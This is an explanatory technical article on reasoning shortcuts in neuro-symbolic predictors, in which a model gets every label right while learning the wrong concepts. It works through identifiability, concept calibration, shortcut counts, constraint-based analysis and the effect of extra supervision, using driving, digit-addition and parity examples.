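# Whether a Model's Uncertainty Reveals Concepts Its Training Data Cannot Determine

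## Concepts, identifiability and calibration

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning system that works in two steps. A neural network first extracts concepts, which are human-understandable properties such as "red light present", from an input. Rules written in advance then turn these concepts into an answer. The usual example is a self-driving car that receives a dashcam image and must stop if and only if the image shows a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its network has learned to output "red light" whenever either is in view, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car would still stop exactly when it should.

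Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut: the system gets the right answers using concepts it has learned wrongly. The mistake does little harm until somebody reuses the concepts. One of their examples puts the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency, and the ambulance then drives on towards people in the road. A milder problem is that the system's explanation for stopping ("red light") is false whenever the image shows only a pedestrian.

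Watching the car's actions will not expose the problem, since a car with correct concepts acts identically. Checking the concepts directly requires images annotated concept by concept, which are expensive and therefore rare. The remaining option is to check the network's stated confidence. If it is lower on "pedestrian" and "red light" than on concepts that the training data do settle, users know which outputs to distrust and can spend a small annotation budget on those concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, required such systems to have high confidence on concepts that no shortcut affects and low confidence on the rest.

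### From image to label

The network in the first step, the concept extractor, takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability for each concept. A simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labeled with safe driving actions, has three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian), and a typical output might be 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The label is the final answer, "stop" or "go". Rules determine the label from the concepts. This example has one rule, which gives "stop" exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light.

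Three yes-or-no concepts allow eight complete assignments, for instance "red light, no pedestrian, no green light". Six of the eight entail "stop". The probability of a label is the total probability of the assignments that entail it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, c \text{ entails } y} p(c \mid x)$$

If the three concepts in the output above are independent given the image, "go" has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, because it requires no red light and no pedestrian. "Stop" has the remaining 0.92. DeepProbLog, perhaps the best-known predictor of this kind, works with this sum directly. Other designs treat uncertain concepts differently. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, use fuzzy logic. But Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 overview that the main designs agree on the label once the extractor puts all its probability on one assignment.

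Training usually has only labels. It adjusts the extractor to make the sum for the correct label as large as possible, and the six "stop" assignments affect that objective only through their total. For an image of a pedestrian, an extractor can put all the probability on "pedestrian", all of it on "red light", or half on each, and the objective has the same value in all three cases. The labels therefore determine the total probability of the group of six but leave open which assignment within it the extractor favours and how confidently. Whether a trained network ends up sure or unsure within the group depends on other things, such as its architecture, its random starting weights and any extra terms in the objective. Answering the question about confidence therefore requires examining particular methods as well as the formula.

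### What unlimited data would settle

Something is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Identifiability therefore separates ambiguity that more data of the same kind would resolve from ambiguity that would remain. A concept extractor is identifiable if only the true extractor reaches the maximum likelihood, meaning that no other extractor fits the labels as well.

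For a network flexible enough to learn any mapping, this fails as soon as two different concept assignments lead to the same observed label. The proof in the 2026 overview is by substitution. If the extractor outputs "red light" for the images whose true assignment is "pedestrian", and is otherwise unchanged, the rules still return the same label. The likelihood is therefore unchanged, and there are two best extractors. More images do not help, even if the training set covers every combination of lights and pedestrians.

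Some rules allow only one reading of the concepts. If two concepts are coded 0 and 1, the label $2C_1 + C_2$ takes a different value for each of the four assignments, so a network that predicts all four labels correctly must have learned both concepts. If the label is instead "$C_1$ or $C_2$", three of the four assignments share a label. Restricting what the network can learn, or training it on several tasks at once, can also reduce the number of possible readings, which can be counted before training.

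Whether the data determine a concept may also depend on the image. Under the driving rule, an image labelled "go" contains neither a pedestrian nor a red light, and every extractor that fits the labels must output that both are absent. An image labelled "stop" determines neither concept. The labels carry no information about green light, which does not occur in the rule as stated, although both papers depict it as the concept that the confused network still gets right. In a stricter variant, "go" also requires a green light. Then one of the eight possible assignments entails "go" and the other seven entail "stop". The "go" images therefore determine all three concepts, while the "stop" images still do not determine whether there is a green light.

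### Calibration, for labels and for concepts

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the stated confidence:

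$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, no two predictions have exactly the same confidence in practice. The workaround is to sort the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

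$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, split into two bins. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 48 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. Forty have confidence 0.60, and 26 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the larger bin and slightly underconfident in the smaller one, and both errors add to the ECE because it uses absolute gaps. If all 100 predictions are put in one bin, the errors partly cancel. Mean confidence is then 0.81 and accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.07 even though the model hasn't changed. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) lists the handling of bins and of multiple classes among the things the original definition left ambiguous.

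Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were markedly overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers are both accurate and well calibrated. Both results concern outputs that had labels in training. A neuro-symbolic predictor predicts both labels and concepts, and one can compute an ECE for each.

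The two can differ completely. In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, 40 show only a red light, 40 show only a pedestrian, and 20 show a clear road. All four extractors below give the right action for every image, with full confidence.

| Extractor | P(red light) on red-light images | P(red light) on pedestrian images | P(red light) on clear images | Label ECE | ECE for "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
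| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red light" for both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Swaps the two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extractor that outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians is certain on all 100 images but right about red lights on only 60, a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. The even split assigns each "stop" image a probability of 0.5 for "red light only" and 0.5 for "pedestrian only". Both entail "stop", so the label confidence stays at 1. On those 80 images, its confidence about the red light is 0.5 and it is right on 40, so its confidence accurately reflects that it cannot tell a pedestrian from a red light.

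Trained systems look more like the middle rows. On a digit-addition task, Marconato and colleagues (in the 2024 paper) measured a label ECE of 0.02 and a concept ECE of 0.69 for the same DeepProbLog model. Temperature scaling, the standard repair, rescales a network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out examples with known answers. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective, but it cannot be used to calibrate the concepts because their annotations are missing.

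### Not knowing, as opposed to chance

A confidence of 0.5 can have different causes. If a lorry hides the traffic light, the image does not contain the answer, and even someone who knew exactly how the concepts work could only give odds, because the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. In the driving case, the rival hypotheses give different meanings to the same visual pattern, which is either what the rule calls a red light or what it calls a pedestrian.

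The theory of reasoning shortcuts mostly assumes that there is no randomness. The main results in both papers suppose that each image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Any uncertainty left in an ideal predictor is then epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty normally shrinks as data accumulate, but here more images with the same sort of label do not reduce it. Reducing it requires a different sort of information, such as a few concept annotations, or a further assumption.

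A single network's output of 0.5 does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. A common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several networks separately and combine them in a deep ensemble. Their average output is the prediction, and their disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the favourable case that Marconato and colleagues describe in the 2024 paper, one network maps both pedestrians and red lights to "red light", another maps both to "pedestrian", and the average is unsure about only those two concepts. But separately trained networks can make the same mistakes. If they all learn the same shortcut, they agree, and the ensemble is as confident as any one of them.

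### Right on average, or low in the right places

Concept calibration and shortcut awareness are different requirements for a predictor's uncertainty. Concept calibration requires that, among predictions with similar confidence, average confidence match concept accuracy. Shortcut awareness requires low confidence wherever the data leave a concept undetermined and high confidence everywhere else. The even split in the table met both requirements, but only because red lights and pedestrians were equally common.

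If the test set instead contains 72 red-light images, 8 pedestrian images and 20 clear ones, the extractor that outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians is wrong on only 8 images in 100, and its concept ECE falls to 0.08. The extractor that splits its confidence evenly between the two still has a confidence of 0.5 on 80 images, of which 90 per cent show a red light. This gap of 0.4 on four fifths of the data gives an ECE of 0.32, four times that of the overconfident extractor. Yet the overconfident extractor assigns the same confidence to the pedestrians it misreads as to a clear road, so its confidence gives no warning to anyone who wants to reuse it in an ambulance.

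Making better use of the training data could not have turned the even split into the right number either. The images may well show that one visual pattern is nine times as common as the other, but they do not show which pattern is the red light, and the label is "stop" for both. A model therefore needs information from outside the training data, or luck, to get the average right on an undetermined concept, though in principle it can be unsure about the concept without either.

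In their 2024 paper, Marconato and colleagues closely link the two demands in practice. They describe shortcut awareness under the heading "calibration" and measure it mainly by concept ECE, with a supplementary plot of the uncertainty for each digit.

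## How training data leave concepts undetermined

Whether a predictor is unsure about the right concepts depends on which concepts its training data leave undetermined. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) worked this out for neuro-symbolic predictors in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They modelled how images and labels are generated, then counted the ways a predictor can misread the concepts and still get every training label right.

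### From true concepts to learned ones

In their account, each example starts from a vector of true concepts $g$, such as "pedestrian, no red light". The image $x$ depends on $g$ and on style, which covers everything visible that is unrelated to the concepts, such as the weather or the slant of a handwritten digit. The label $y$ depends only on $g$, through the rules. The model is given the correct rules, and it would face further ambiguity if it had to learn them.

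The theory relies on the two assumptions that rule out randomness. First, the concepts can be recovered from the input, so two different concept vectors never produce the same image. Second, the rules are deterministic, so each concept vector leads to exactly one label. Digit addition meets the second assumption because two digits have only one sum.

The two assumptions also make it possible to analyze an extractor without considering pixels. A function $\alpha$, called a concept remapping, describes what the extractor has learned by mapping true concept vectors to learned ones. If the extractor is right, $\alpha$ is the identity. If it also outputs "red light" for pedestrians, $\alpha$ maps "pedestrian only" to "red light only". A remapping other than the identity is a reasoning shortcut if $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$ for every concept vector $g$ that occurs in training, where $\beta$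 represents the rules.

### Two counts

The number of remappings that preserve the labels is then

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Bigl\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for every } g \in \text{supp}(G)\Bigr\}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the remappings that the network is able to learn and $\text{supp}(G)$ contains the concept vectors present in the training data. The total includes the identity, so the number of shortcuts is one lower.

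Without the green light, the driving rule covers four kinds of scene: a clear road, a pedestrian only, a red light only, and both. Only the clear road means "go", so every label-preserving remapping maps it to itself. Each of the three "stop" scenes can map to any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, if the network can learn any mapping and the training set covers every case, a label with $M$ concept vectors behind it multiplies the count by $M^M$. With the green light included, six vectors mean "stop" and two mean "go", so the total rises to $6^6 \times 2^2$, or 186,624.

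The second case is digit addition, where the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. Suppose one network reads each digit separately and can output any value from 0 to 9. The training set has two examples, an image of 4 and 5 with the label 9, and an image of 3 and 2 with the label 5. Ten ordered pairs of values add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 remappings of these four digits fit the training set.

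A third example, 4 + 3 = 7, cuts the number to 6. In each of the six, the network reads 4 and 2 too high by some amount and 3 and 5 too low by the same amount. The errors cancel in all three sums because each sum has one even digit and one odd digit. The amount can be any whole number from −2 to 3, since beyond those limits some reading would fall outside the range from 0 to 9. Adding the example 4 + 4 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because two errors in the same direction add up instead of canceling.

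These totals cover only the four digits in the training set. No label constrains how the network reads other digits, so it could read a 7 as anything.

### Rules, data, objective, architecture

Each part of the formula corresponds to one cause of shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues name four.

The rules determine how many concept vectors share a label, regardless of how a system implements its reasoning. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss (a training penalty on concepts that contradict the label) all have the same deterministic shortcuts, those in which the extractor is certain of a single concept vector for each input. Switching between these designs therefore does not remove the shortcuts.

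The number of possible remappings depends on which combinations of concepts appear in the training data. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the labels don't constrain how the network classifies that scene, and it may even classify it as a clear road. In the driving example, this raises the number of remappings from 27 to 36. Some of the additional remappings would make the car drive on when it first met such a scene, so testing on new combinations could at least expose them. The original 27 remain possible even when the training data include every combination.

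The training objective determines which remappings are allowed. Training on labels alone allows any remapping that keeps the labels correct, but an additional term in the objective can penalise some of these remappings.

The architecture determines which remappings are available. If the label is whether two bits differ, an unrestricted network has 16 label-preserving remappings. A network that reads each bit separately, with the same weights for both, has only 2, the correct one and the one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. In the driving example, the correct reading would be the only one left if the pedestrian output could depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the red-light output only on the light. But building such a network requires already knowing which part of the image is the pedestrian and which is the light. For real dashcam images, this requires bounding boxes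 or a separate object detector, which may itself make mistakes.

Marconato and colleagues tested the effect on tasks whose training sets contained every combination of concepts. For each of the three designs, they trained networks until 30 had a near-optimal likelihood, then checked how many of these had learned a shortcut. All of them had learned one when the label was the parity of three bits. For digit addition, the share was 96.7 per cent with DeepProbLog, 82.9 per cent with the Semantic Loss and 100 per cent with Logic Tensor Networks. When the networks were modified to process each concept separately, the share fell to zero for every design on both tasks. Networks therefore do learn the shortcuts in the count in practice, at least on these small tasks.

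### Confusion sets

The confusion set of a true concept vector contains every vector that some label-preserving remapping can send it to. In the driving example, the confusion set of "pedestrian only" contains "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both", while the confusion set of the clear road contains only the clear road itself. The data determine a concept for a scene if the concept has the same value in every member of the scene's confusion set. If the value varies, a shortcut-aware predictor should be uncertain about that concept.

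The same definition works for single digits when one network reads them all. After the first two sums, the confusion set of 4 contains all ten values and that of 3 contains the values from 0 to 5. Adding the sum 4 + 3 = 7 shrinks the set for 4 to the values from 2 to 7. The set for 3 is unchanged, even though the number of remappings falls from 60 to 6. The new sum mainly ties the digits together, so that fixing the reading of 4 also fixes the other three. Confusion sets don't show these ties, so a model that picked a value for each digit independently from its own set would often get the sums wrong.

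### Why uncertainty need not cost accuracy

Under the two assumptions, a predictor with the best possible likelihood assigns probability 1 to the correct label. Its extractor must therefore put all its probability on concept vectors that entail that label, but it can divide the probability among those vectors in any way.

Any such division is a mixture of label-preserving remappings. Suppose that an extractor, given a scene with only a pedestrian, assigns probability 0.7 to "red light only" and 0.3 to "pedestrian only", and that it classifies the other three scenes correctly. Its output is the weighted average of a remapping that changes "pedestrian only" to "red light only", with weight 0.7, and the identity, with weight 0.3. If the extractor divides its probability in several scenes, each choice of one reading per scene defines a remapping, whose weight is the product of the probabilities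 of the chosen readings. Every remapping with a positive weight preserves the labels, because the extractor gave no probability to a reading that didn't.

Conversely, if each remapping in a mixture gives the correct label with probability 1, so does their weighted average. Marconato and colleagues proved both directions for systems based on probabilistic logic, including DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss.

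A predictor can spread its belief over all the competing readings without losing any label accuracy, which is the theory's most useful result about confidence. For example, a predictor that weights all 27 driving remappings equally would still stop every time it should, while giving "pedestrian" and "red light" each a probability of 2/3 on every "stop" image and 0 on a clear road.

There is a complication at the level of single images. Marconato and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, define the remapping of an extractor as its average output over all images with the same true concepts:

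$$\alpha_f(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid g)}\,[f(x)]$$

If the average is certain, the output must be the same on essentially every such image. An average of one half could mean that the extractor is unsure about every pedestrian, or that it is certain that pedestrians in dark coats are red lights and the rest are pedestrians. Both extractors have the same remapping and perfect labels, but only the unsure one gives its user any warning. A mixture therefore does not guarantee low confidence on any particular image.

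The mixture result implies that if the identity is the only label-preserving remapping, any predictor with maximum likelihood has the true concepts, because there is nothing else to mix. The 2026 overview reports an extension by Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) to other kinds of reasoning. The extension requires that when two concept vectors with different labels are blended, the model's confidence in its top label always be lower than the higher of its confidences for the two vectors separately. If the rules are not deterministic, there may be optimal extractors that are not mixtures of deterministic ones, and these may even be the only optima. Many practical systems also treat the concepts as independent given the image, so they cannot represent every mixture.

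### What a finite sample can guarantee

The counts assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. Practitioners have neither and want to know whether a small error on labels implies a small error on concepts. Marconato and colleagues collect the known answers in their overview.

Yang and colleagues (2024) give the negative answer. They measure errors by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true value. Label risk $\mathcal{R}_Y$ is the average loss on labels, concept risk $\mathcal{R}_C$ is the average loss on concept vectors, and the shortcut risk is the difference, $\mathcal{R}_C - \mathcal{R}_Y$. They define the complexity of the rules as the number of concept vectors that a label excludes, averaged over the labels. In the stricter driving task, where "go" also requires a green light, "go" excludes seven of the eight vectors and "stop" excludes one. If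 a quarter of the images have the label "go", the complexity is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.5. It would reach its maximum of 7 if every label left exactly one vector.

They prove that whenever the complexity is below the maximum, some extractor has zero label risk and arbitrarily large concept risk. So low label risk alone does not bound shortcut risk. This happens because the extractor can move probability from the true vector to another vector with the same label, and the log loss grows without limit as the true vector's probability approaches zero.

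This result describes the worst extractor, which training won't necessarily find. The infinite loss also requires the extractor to be practically certain of something false. An extractor that spreads its probability evenly over $m$ vectors with the same label has a log loss of only $\log m$ on each such image, or about 1.1 for the three "stop" scenes. This uncertainty limits the log loss but doesn't make the concepts correct.

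Wang and colleagues (2023) give a positive result for networks that apply the same reader to each of $k$ separate inputs. It requires the rules to be "$k$-unambiguous", which means that when all $k$ inputs have the same concept value, different values always lead to different labels. Addition of two digits meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. Testing whether two bits differ does not, since 0 and 0 get the same label as 1 and 1. When the condition holds, the share of wrongly read concepts is at most of the order of the label error to the power $1/k$, as the label error goes to zero. For two digits, a label error of 1 per cent would allow a concept error of up to 10 per cent, up to a constant factor. The number of examples needed to guarantee a concept error below $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$, so it rises quickly as inputs are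 added.

However, the condition on the rules is not sufficient for every training set. A training set with only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 follows the rules of addition but still allows 60 remappings. The argument requires examples in which both digits are the same. If the network reads every 4 as a 6, it will get the sum of two 4s wrong, but this error will appear in training only if the training set includes such pairs.

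According to the overview, He and Li (2025) also reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They turn the task into a set of constraints on how the network may read each concept. The task is learnable exactly when the constraints have one solution. If they have several, the concept error that remains as data accumulate depends on the disagreement among those solutions.

### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

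Takemura, Inoue and Nishino extended the constraint view in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (April 2026). They ask whether a set of constraints leaves exactly one way to match network outputs with concept names. They concentrate on one-to-one matchings, which excludes the car that outputs "red light" for both hazards. Six of the 27 driving remappings are one-to-one.

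One way to check for shortcuts is to take a valid matching, swap two of its concept values and see whether the constraints still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues proved that the correct matching can be unique only if every such swap breaks the constraints, but that this condition does not guarantee uniqueness. Their counterexample has three outputs with the values 0, 1 and 2, each of which must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the constraints, but shifting all three values by one step or by two satisfies them, so there are two shortcuts.

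The digit example behaves similarly after the third sum. Any two of the six remaining remappings differ on all four digits, so no single swap turns one into another, and checking only swaps would miss all five shortcuts. The example also illustrates their point about connections. The first two sums share no digits, so the pair 4 and 5 can vary independently of the pair 3 and 2. The third sum connects the pairs and removes most, but not all, of this freedom.

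A general test is hard to compute. A second valid matching can be verified quickly once found, but showing that none exists may require searching an enormous number of candidates. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and that counting them is #P-complete. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method is fast on every such problem. For small problems, their algorithm finds every alternative by exhaustive search, and other software approximates the count.

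They also calculate how many concept labels would resolve the ambiguity. With $k$ shortcuts and $r$ possible concept values, at least $\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil$ labels are necessary, because each label distinguishes at most $r$ cases. Labelling every output on which the valid matchings disagree is always sufficient. In one of their examples, with eight valid matchings and four values, two well-chosen labels identify the correct matching. Resolving the 60 possible remappings of digits also takes at least two labels, and two are enough because the correct reading of 4 determines that of 5, and the correct reading of 3 determines that of 2.

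### What additional supervision rules out

Concept labels, extra tasks and reconstruction remove different remappings. The formula gives the following totals for the two running examples, each including the correct reading.

| Added to the original labels | Driving | Two digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 60 |
| Reconstruction of the input | 6 | 36 |
| One extra task | 4 (emergency rule) | 4 (product of the digits) |
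| Some concept labels | 4 (pedestrians) | 6 (the digit 4) |
| Enough concept labels | 1 | 1 |

Concept labels rule out any remapping that contradicts them, but they don't directly constrain cases they don't cover. In the driving example, labelling pedestrians in every kind of scene leaves four remappings. All four identify pedestrians correctly, but they differ over whether a red light is also present when there is a pedestrian. The confusion set of "pedestrian only" now contains "pedestrian only" and "both", so a shortcut-aware predictor should be confident about the pedestrian and uncertain about the light. Guaranteeing that an unrestricted network has no shortcuts may require annotating every concept in every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

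An extra task works like a second rule that the same concepts must satisfy. Suppose the car also trains on emergencies, in which it must stop for pedestrians but may ignore red lights. The new labels reveal whether there is a pedestrian, so the same four remappings remain as with pedestrian labels. Some tasks rule out more remappings than others. In the digit example, asking which of the two digits is larger leaves 15 of the 60 remappings, while asking for their product leaves 4.

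The 2026 overview mistakenly says that the sum and the product together leave only the correct reading of these two examples. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. Adding the pair 4 and 3, with the sum 7 and the product 12, would remove the three remaining shortcuts.

Reconstruction adds a second network, a decoder, that must redraw the input from the extracted concepts and a separate description of style. This rules out merging, because if 2 and 4 both become "4", the decoder lacks the information to redraw the right digit. It does not prevent one-to-one confusions, since a decoder can learn to draw a 5 whenever the concept is "4". All six remappings that remain after 4 + 3 = 7 are one-to-one, so reconstruction would remove none of them. The formal guarantee also assumes that concepts and style stay separate. If the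 style description can carry the identity of the digit, the decoder can redraw the image from that, and the concepts can merge again.

In practice the gains are less regular. Marconato and colleagues trained on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones, and used networks that read each digit separately. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Without extra help, label predictions scored between 85 and 99, depending on the design, while concept predictions scored below 1. Reconstruction alone did not improve the concept scores. Concept labels alone raised the concept score to 21.5 for the Semantic Loss, but DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks stayed below 1. Concept labels combined with a term that pushes the network to use all digit values equally often raised the score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog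 and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 41.5 for the Semantic Loss.

Adding the extra task worked better. On three digit pairs, DeepProbLog scored 0 on concepts when trained only on sums, 37.6 when trained only on products, and 99.8 when trained on both. The other two designs also scored at least 98 when trained on both tasks.

On the full version of the dashcam dataset, which has 21 concepts and four actions, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 while its label score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Under the theory's assumptions, correct concepts should never reduce label accuracy. But for many images in which the right action was to turn left, the annotators had marked as absent the concepts needed to infer that action, so the concept labels conflicted with the action labels.

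In the overview, Marconato and colleagues report that all three kinds of supervision are formally guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts. So are processing separate objects separately and using prototypes, which anchor each concept to a few annotated examples. If concepts form well-separated clusters in the network's internal representation, prototypes reduce the number as much as full concept labels do. Spreading predictions evenly over concept values and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, have no such guarantee. Smoothing, which keeps the extractor from assigning all probability to any one concept vector, lowers a bound on shortcut risk and rules out deterministic shortcuts, but a smooth mixture of two shortcuts can still get every label right.

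A guarantee of fewer shortcuts does not ensure that none remain. An extra task that repeats the original rule does not change the number of shortcuts, and reconstruction still allows five wrong interpretations of the driving scenes.

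## When the rules linking concepts to answers are also learned

In the driving example, an output is named "red light" because of its role in the traffic rule. Many systems have no such rule and also learn the step from concepts to answers from data. These concept-based models pair a concept extractor with a simple learned layer, usually a linear one, so that people can see which concepts led to a prediction. If nobody annotates the concepts, the outputs have no names, and users have to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

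A model that also learns the rules has more ways to go wrong, because it can adjust the rules to suit badly learned concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2025) extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to this case.

### Correct up to relabelling

Suppose a model adds two handwritten digits, but outputs "7" for every 3 and "3" for every 7. If it has also learned an addition table with 3 and 7 exchanged, it is right about everything except the names, which nobody gave it. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept such a model as correct. Their term is "intended semantics", and it requires that

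$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\bigl(P_\pi^{-1}\, \psi^{-1}(c)\bigr)$$

where $\beta^*$ is the true set of rules and $\beta$ the learned one. The permutation $P_\pi$ may reorder the concepts, and $\psi$ may rename the values of each concept separately, as long as no two values get the same name. The learned rules have to undo both changes before applying the true rules. A model that fits the training labels as well as possible without meeting this definition has a joint reasoning shortcut.

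Under this definition, a model that has a shortcut when the rules and their vocabulary come from outside can have the intended semantics when it learns its own rules. An example is a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 when the label is whether two bits differ.

### The parity example

The task is now to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training set contains every pair of digits except those with an even digit followed by an odd one.

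A model can get all of these right without recognising any of the digits, by outputting 1 for odd digits and 0 for even digits, then subtracting the second output from the first. Two even digits give 0 − 0 = 0, two odd digits give 1 − 1 = 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1 − 0 = 1. But for a 4 followed by a 7, the model computes 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a valid label.

More varied training data would fix only one of the model's two faults. Adding pairs such as 4 and 7 would rule out subtraction, but the model could still reduce each digit to its parity and learn the rule "odd if the two outputs differ". That rule would label all 100 pairs correctly, yet the model would still be unable to tell a 3 from a 7.

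### Counting the joint shortcuts

When the rules were given, the count ran over remappings. It now runs over pairs of a remapping and a set of rules. If the true concepts determine the label and the image determines the true concepts, the number of deterministic joint shortcuts is

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\Bigl\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \ \text{ for every } g \in \text{supp}(G)\Bigr\} \;-\; C[\mathcal{G}]$$

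The last term removes the pairs with the intended semantics. It equals the number of ways to rename each concept's values times the number of ways to reorder concepts that have equally many values. For two digits that the model may rename separately, it is 2 × 10! × 10!, or about 26 trillion equally correct models.

The shortcuts in the parity task can be counted by hand if the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, every pair occurs in training, and one network reads both digits. With the rule given, the network must either preserve the parity of every digit (four ways) or reverse it for every digit (two ways). Five of these six readings are shortcuts. With learned rules, the six one-to-one renamings all have the intended semantics, but the network can also merge 0 and 2, in six ways. The rules are a table with nine entries, and a model that merges 0 and 2 uses only four of them. Each of the other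 five can be "odd" or "even", so every merged reading goes with 32 tables, and there are 192 joint shortcuts.

For this case, Bortolotti and colleagues report 11 shortcuts when the rules are given and 384 when they are learned. These counts result if the model may also swap the positions of the two digits. With eight digit values, they report about 262,000 and 5 × 10²⁰.

Most of that increase comes from table entries that never affect a prediction. If tables that differ only in unused entries count as one, the number for eight digits falls to about 4.2 million, or 16 times the number when the rules are given. The unused entries are harmless until somebody corrects a concept by hand or reuses the rules with a better extractor, because the model then has to look up combinations that training never constrained.

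### When ruling out the deterministic shortcuts is enough

The formula counts only models that assign all their probability to one concept vector per input. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if the count is zero, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended semantics, including models that spread their probability over several vectors. The theorem uses the two assumptions behind the count and the earlier condition, which they call extremality, that blending concept vectors with different labels lowers the model's confidence. DeepProbLog meets this condition because it adds up probabilities, so a 70/30 blend of a "stop" vector and a "go" vector gives "stop" a probability of 0.7.

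A model that mixes the correct reading with one that doesn't fit the labels cannot reach the maximum likelihood. For some training input, the two readings lead to different labels, so by extremality the model's confidence there is below 1. The maximum likelihood requires full confidence in every correct label.

### What trained models learn

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the theory on digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts when one network reads each digit separately, and on parity, which has many. DeepProbLog received the true rules. The other models learned theirs:

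- a concept bottleneck model, whose rule layer assigns weights to pairs of digit values
- Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a truth table using fuzzy logic, and a variant of it that uses probabilities
- a self-explaining network, whose rules may vary from input to input
- bears*, an ensemble of several extractors that share one learned truth table

Before scoring the concepts, they matched learned values to true ones with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing. A model that is correct except for the names of its values therefore loses no points. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1.

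| Model | Concepts (addition) | Labels (parity) | Concepts (parity) | Learned rules (parity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| bears* | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

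On parity, the learned rules do no better than guessing when given the true digits. Deep Symbolic Learning and its variant also scored 0.80 on a measure of how far a model merges concepts, the score of a model that uses only two of the ten digit values. They had evidently learned something very close to the parity shortcut.

Even on addition, the concept bottleneck model learned good concepts only with a small extra term that encouraged it to spread its probability over the digit values. Without the term, its label score was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. Someone checking only label accuracy would have missed the problem. The model's likelihood was also worse, so it had probably not reached the optimum that the theorem is about.

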